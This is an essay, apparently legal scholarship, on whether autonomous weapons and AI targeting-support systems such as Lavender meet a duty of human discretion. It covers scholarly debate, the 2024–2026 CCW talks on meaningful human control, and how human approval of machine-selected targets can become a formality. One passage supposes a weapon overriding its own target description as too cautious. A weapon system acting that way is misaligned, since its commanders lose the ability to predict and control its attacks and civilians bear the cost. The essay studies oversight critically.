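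When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian passenger jet in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, the captain had tentatively taken the aircraft to be hostile. Crew members more than once raised the possibility that it was civilian, but the captain did not change his mind. In Kabul in 2021, American drone operators expected a suicide attack from a car of a particular make and model. They discounted signs that they were watching the wrong car, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In experiments with operators of the Patriot air defence system, misleading information about an aircraft impaired their judgment more when it came early, because they then failed to correct their first impression. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to fire on people they could not positively identify as combatants.

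Some of this evidence also counts against Bassok, because the quick, unreasoned reactions that sometimes stop a soldier from joining a massacre can also make a soldier kill an unarmed man. When researchers briefly showed American cadets the faces of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress, the cadets became more likely to mistake a tool for a gun and shoot.

Lieblich and Benvenisti could accept all of Heller's evidence and still hold that a licensing officer who never reads the files breaches the duty of discretion, as does a captain who won't reconsider. Their argument requires only that a person is able to comply with the duty and a programmed weapon is not. This position is consistent, but it does little for civilians, because tired and frightened people rarely exercise the discretion they are capable of.

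Heller also uses their main treaty provision, the duty of constant care in Article 57(1), against them. He argues that if a state could reduce civilian casualties by using an autonomous weapon in place of soldiers, this duty would oblige it to do so. The wording allows both readings, since care is something a person exercises, but its purpose here is to spare civilians. Still, a state that had a demonstrably safer weapon and did not use it would have trouble claiming that it had taken constant care.

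His other challenge concerns respect for the individual. If it is wrong to kill someone whom nobody has individually considered, then a good deal of ordinary gunnery is wrong too, because armies have long fired without choosing a particular target. A helicopter crew that detects a submarine can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which will seek out any submarine in range. Soldiers use barrage fire to fill an area, and in "reconnaissance by fire" they shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back. Lieblich's reply about artillery, that little can change while a shell is in the air, addresses the risk that new people will arrive, but it does not show that anyone considered the people already there.

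In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a commentary on Heller's article, Schwarz and Renic (2025) deny that critics need to believe in good or rational soldiers. They argue that the law of war developed around flawed human beings, and that a soldier who fires at a suspected position still understands what it means to kill someone, which a machine does not. Their stronger objection is that Heller idealises too, because he compares a frightened soldier who has not slept for 36 hours with a weapon that works as its designers hope. Real targeting systems learn from incomplete, outdated or artificial data, so the tired soldier should be compared with the weapon an army would field. Their claim that AI is useful mainly for narrow tasks in closed settings is no longer a fair description of the technology in general, though it may still apply to a weapon trained on a few thousand pictures of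 vehicles.

None of this settles whether killing by machine is wrong regardless of results. Heller admits that he cannot rebut people who think it is, because one either accepts their premises or rejects them.

### Whether a machine can reconsider

Later developments could undermine the premise about metacognition more easily than the rest of the argument. In a passage that Heller quotes from the 2016 chapter, Lieblich and Benvenisti denied that a machine is capable of "altering its algorithms through a process that could be equated to human learning".

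This joins two abilities, but some machines now have one without the other. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually keep the same internal settings after training, so in that sense they don't alter their algorithms as they work. Yet they can write out a line of reasoning, detect a mistake in it, and start again. In the example of the irrigation pipes, such a model might well detect that its description no longer picked out fighters, even though no programmer had foreseen the pipes. The premise is therefore no longer a safe claim about all machines, but it may often hold for weapons, since a small drone that matches camera images against a stored description doesn't check its own reasoning in this way.

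A defender of the premise could say that the language model is still carrying out its programming, only in a more complicated way. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar whom Heller quotes, argues that a machine follows its programming even when nobody could have foreseen what it would do. But if following its programming disqualifies a machine from exercising discretion, no machine could ever qualify, and Lieblich expressly left open that one might. A test that a machine could pass has to examine how the machine handles the case, including whether it can recognise that its instructions do not fit.

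A weapon that passed the test would create a new problem for the army, because if it can decide that its target description has become useless, it can also decide that the description is too cautious. The better the weapon meets Lieblich and Benvenisti's condition, the less its commander can predict what it will do, and unpredictability was half of their case against relying on the commander's decision to launch.

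Better machines would answer only the concern about the quality of decisions. Accuracy would not settle whether a machine's attention to a person's circumstances counts as respect for that person, or who may hold public power. A stranger who decided every licence application correctly would still have no authority to grant a licence. An administrative lawyer could say the same of a machine with perfect judgment, and could add that somebody has to answer for the decision afterwards. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), another reply to Heller, addresses accountability for mistakes in targeting. Lieblich's argument does not rest on public office, however, since a sufficiently reflective machine could meet its condition. A legislature could also authorise a machine, as it authorises officials, which would answer the point about office without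 making the machine's decisions any more respectful.

### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) offer the most substantial recent alternative in *Programmed to Obey*. They drop the claim that human judgment is better and assume that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers. Their objection is that this law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so soldiers may hold back, and a weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds removes that possibility.

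Shany and Shereshevsky illustrate this with a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not fire, partly because someone holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". Shany and Shereshevsky value the fact that Orwell could choose not to shoot, for a good reason or for none, and that the running man could hope he would make that choice. They do not rely on Orwell's compassion, since soldiers also feel anger and hatred. If only machines were shooting, they argue, people on both sides would know that the outcome was fixed. An army that had used only some of the force the law allows might also begin to use all of it, all the time.

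Shany and Shereshevsky place the 2016 chapter among works that treat human reflection as essential to a justified killing. They object that such views do not explain how a soldier's lawful decision to fire differs from the decision of the people who programmed and deployed an autonomous weapon. Their own answer is that the soldier can still decline to fire at the last moment.

This freedom differs from discretion more than it may seem to. Administrative law exists largely to stop officials from acting on whim. An official who waived one person's tax bill because she liked his clothes would be abusing the power. Lieblich and Benvenisti want somebody to consider the target for the right reasons, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky want somebody who is free to spare the target for any reason. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument works better where the duty of discretion is weakest, in the desert or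 on the open sea, where every person present is an enemy combatant. It helps civilians less, because nobody may deliberately attack them and they mostly need attackers to get the facts right.

Bassok's objection also applies here. International law leaves the parties to a war free not to attack, but a soldier ordered to fire has no such freedom under military law. Orwell could choose because, as far as the story goes, nobody had ordered him to shoot that man. Shany and Shereshevsky recognise that soldiers act under heavy pressure from their organisations. The freedom they describe is therefore often practical rather than legal. A soldier can refuse and accept the punishment, or miss on purpose. That freedom may still be worth preserving, but an army could reasonably ask why the law should protect its soldiers' ability to disobey.

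Shany and Shereshevsky do not claim that the treaties already ban autonomous weapons. They look for a basis in the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that appeals to the laws of humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule applies, and find more support in human rights law. They also acknowledge a discouraging precedent. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross used general principles to argue that attackers should use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, and important states and commentators largely rejected that argument. Shany and Shereshevsky think their own argument is stronger, because nobody disputes that the law permits attacks without requiring them.

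That is true, but it doesn't show that somebody must keep the freedom not to attack until the last second. The law permits people to sell their houses and does not oblige them to, and it does not follow that sellers must stay free to change their minds until the buyer has moved in. A commander who decides whether to launch a weapon has also used the freedom not to attack. To show that this freedom must last longer, Shany and Shereshevsky need their argument about dignity, and the permissive structure of the law adds rather little to that argument.

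Shany and Shereshevsky allow that the argument could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. In an invented example, soldiers in 1,000 encounters would spare 20 enemy fighters whom they could lawfully kill, and would kill 30 civilians by mistake. A machine would spare none of those fighters and kill 10 civilians. Using the machine would therefore kill 20 more fighters and 20 fewer civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky say that their argument makes such a trade harder to justify, but not by how much. Most people would probably choose the machine here. The case for the soldier is stronger if soldiers often hold back, but a handful of war memoirs cannot show how often they do.

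Engineers might also build a weapon that spares some people, such as anyone who is bathing or half-dressed. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that this would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan such a weapon. They add that it would still be following a script when it spared someone. Lieblich and Benvenisti would object in the same way to a rule of mercy written in advance, but a machine that could recognise an unforeseen reason to spare someone would come close to meeting their condition.

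## Human approval of machine-selected targets, 2016 to 2026

Both the duty of discretion and the freedom to hold back require a person who actually decides on an attack. Diplomats discuss this as "meaningful human control", the human involvement that any use of force should include, but they disagree about what it involves. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, noted that even supporters of the requirement disagree about what makes control meaningful.

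Lieblich proposed a definition at the end of the Geneva statement. Lieblich argued that since only human beings can exercise true discretion, they "should make final targeting decisions when human lives are affected". Under this definition, a person must decide on each attack that could kill, and approving the software or the search area in advance is not enough. Lieblich specified who decides and when, but not how much that person has to know. The omission mattered less in 2016, because the debate was about weapons that attack without anyone's approval.

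### Rival definitions

Three days before Lieblich spoke, Human Rights Watch published *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). It argued that humans should make decisions to use force because they have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations. In practice this is close to Lieblich's definition, since both require somebody to judge the case at hand. Lieblich adds a reason why the state owes that judgment to the person under attack. Both arguments become weaker if machines acquire the ability to make such judgments.

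Governments have moved towards a looser standard. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts drafted text for governments negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The December version of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A state could provide this by limiting the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and either a person must be able to switch it off in time or it must be able to disable itself.

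None of these measures requires a person to decide on a particular target. A commander could send a weapon into one valley for two hours to destroy at most five armoured vehicles, and comply with them all without knowing which crews would die. Under Lieblich's definition, nobody has made the final decision about those crews. The off switch lets an operator stop the attack if an unforeseen fact emerges, as *British Oxygen* would require, but only if somebody is watching.

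In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed stricter limits, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. The restriction therefore addresses much of Lieblich's worry about changing circumstances without requiring a human to decide on each target. It does less to address the argument from respect, because tanks and warships have people inside them.

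### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. It also listed the cuts made after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final version omits predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations, and it refers only to humanitarian law where earlier drafts covered all international law. The last change does the most damage to Lieblich's argument, because the case for a duty of discretion towards enemy soldiers depends on human rights law.

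The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drew a distinction that fits Lieblich's argument surprisingly well. According to a United Nations transcript, he distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the weapon chooses. A weapon that chooses within a category counts as autonomous. The same distinction separates a commander who fires at two men in a yard from one who approves a description of men with mortars. But the experts used it to define autonomous weapons, and defining them does not make them unlawful.

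Several states also made clear that they thought they had accepted little. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Later that month, Russia told the committee preparing the treaty's Seventh Review Conference that states should choose the forms of control for themselves.

By then 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. As ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules. Lieblich's definition therefore remains a proposal, and the governments negotiating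 on the subject have been moving away from it.

### Software that proposes targets

The talks concern weapons that attack without an operator's intervention. The experts' definition does not cover AI decision-support systems, because these propose or rank targets for a person to approve. According to Acheson's record of the session where Lieblich spoke, Christof Heyns had already warned that people were getting used to deferring to fast machines. Acheson concluded from this that humans must control the analysis and selection of targets as well as each attack. Lieblich also mentioned such deference, but only by commanders who launch autonomous weapons.

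Lieblich seems to have published little on decision-support software since 2016. As of November 2026, the publication list on Tel Aviv University's website has no title devoted to it, though Lieblich also comments often in the press. The list includes a 2021 article on the "humanization" of the law on when states may go to war, which is closer to duties owed to individuals than to targeting. Applying the 2016 test to decision support therefore extends it, and the result should not be attributed to Lieblich.

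When an officer approves a name from a list, a human has made the final decision, which satisfies the wording of Lieblich's definition. But the officer may not have exercised discretion. A licensing officer who signs whatever a computer recommends has given up discretion as much as one who follows a fixed rule.

The best-known test case is Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) describes it as searching surveillance data for patterns that suggest membership of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. GRIP, a Belgian research group, reports in *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) that Lavender helped to list 37,000 people as potential targets in the first weeks of the war. Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported on the system in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, that they often spent about 20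 seconds on a name before approving an attack. They mainly checked that the target was male, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

The army denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts examine each target independently. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) quotes Israeli experts who place Lavender at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target. An article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of an association of Jewish lawyers, describes later stages in which legal advisers check the facts and the lawfulness of an attack.

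If the army's account is right, Lavender works like an informant's tip, and the duty of discretion falls on the people who investigate the tip. If Abraham's sources are right, the list comes close to determining who becomes a target. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the reported error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people did not belong on it. These figures do not show how many people the army attacked, or how many of the listed names received only 20 seconds.

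### What an approver must know, have time for and be free to refuse

An approver first needs to know why a person is on the list, because disagreeing with the software requires that information. Suppose a system lists 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and a human approves every name that stays on the list. An officer who checks only that each target is a man might catch ten of the mistakes, for instance where the software has confused a fighter with his sister. That leaves 90 wrong names among 990, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 9. An analyst who goes back to the intercepted calls and catches 80 of the mistakes leaves 20 wrong names among 920, or about 2 per cent.

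Officers do not always have that information. According to a former senior Israeli military official cited by the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or from AI, which made it hard to evaluate. An internal audit found that some systems for processing Arabic misunderstood important slang. Software also helped estimate how many civilians a bombing might harm. A commander could therefore receive both the target and the estimate of civilian harm from software, and have no independent basis for doubting either.

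Even if a man is correctly listed as a fighter, he might be in a stairwell full of neighbours when the bomb is due to fall. Somebody has to consider that at the time of the attack, because the duty to cancel in Article 57(2)(b) also applies to attacks on correctly identified fighters.

Whether 20 seconds is enough to approve a target depends on how much human attention the case has already had. An officer who has followed a man for a week may need only a few seconds to sign the order. The problem arises if the case gets no human attention beyond those 20 seconds. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told the UN experts in 2018 that a person with limited time to veto a target risks focusing only on the existing evidence and accepting it, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*. An approver in that position might reject an obvious mistake, but is unlikely to look for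 a fact that the software has missed.

Software could also give people more time. At the 2016 meeting the United States argued that teams of humans and machines had made "tactical patience" possible, letting soldiers wait while they confirmed a target and looked for civilians. On Lieblich's account, a state that used the software this way would be taking its duty more seriously. But if an army uses the time it saves to strike more targets, each target gets no more attention than before. In "The Need for Speed", a 2024 essay on the blog Opinio Juris, Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey wrote about speed and the harm that unregulated decision-support systems do to civilians.

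An approver must also be free to refuse, which depends more on the organisation than on the software. If an officer can approve with a click but has to justify each refusal in writing, the army has made approving much easier than refusing. The officer needs to be able to stop a strike because of a fact that the list does not reflect, without risking their career. As Bassok's criticism makes clear, this doesn't require a general right to disagree with the war.

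An old file might list a building as a barracks when it has since become a school. An officer who trusts the file would make the same mistake with a paper map, so the software may not be at fault. But if somebody warns the officers responsible and nobody with the power to stop the strike considers the warning, the army fails Lord Reid's condition, and having a human approve the strike does not protect the children.

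In the *JUSTICE* article, other lawyers argue for keeping a person involved for the sake of better decisions, public trust, accountability and human dignity. Better decisions and human dignity match Lieblich's two reasons for the duty of discretion. Accountability is a separate problem because a system that cannot explain its output may hinder investigations of possible violations. The main remedy the article discusses is a legal review before an army adopts the technology. Such a review can reveal that a system misreads Arabic slang, but it takes place before anyone knows who the targets will be, so it cannot replace discretion in a particular case.

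Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about restraint also applies differently when software proposes the targets. They value the freedom to spare a lawful target, and an officer who approves targets formally keeps it. Orwell spared an enemy soldier because he saw the man running with his trousers in his hands. An officer looking at a name, a score and a set of coordinates has far less reason to show restraint. A live video feed might restore some of that reason, but only if the officer has time to watch it.

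### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in consumer credit in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had arrived at her score. The agency gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

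The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise companies could avoid the rule by dividing the work between them, and the applicant could not get an explanation from the bank, because the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The senior Israeli officers who could not tell whether a finding came from an analyst or a machine were in much the same position as the bank.

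The ruling interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the rule in Directive 95/46 that Lieblich had cited. It does not govern targeting. The regulation excludes national security and defence, and it allows automated decisions if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Israel is also not a member of the European Union. The ruling is relevant to Lieblich's principle of equal moral worth, which compares how a state treats foreigners with how it treats its own people. A European army that relied on target scores as heavily as banks rely on credit scores would give the people it might kill less protection than its own law gives loan applicants.

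The court's approach also suggests how to tell whether human approval is meaningful, which Lieblich's definition does not. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An inquiry into targeting could similarly compare the software's proposals with the officers' decisions. Suppose a system is wrong about one name in ten, its errors are independent, and an officer has approved 50 names in a row. The chance that all 50 were correct is about 1 in 200, so the officer has almost certainly approved at least one person who should not have been on the list. Hundreds of approvals without a refusal would be strong evidence that the software was making the decisions, though a few refusals would not prove that the officer considered each case.
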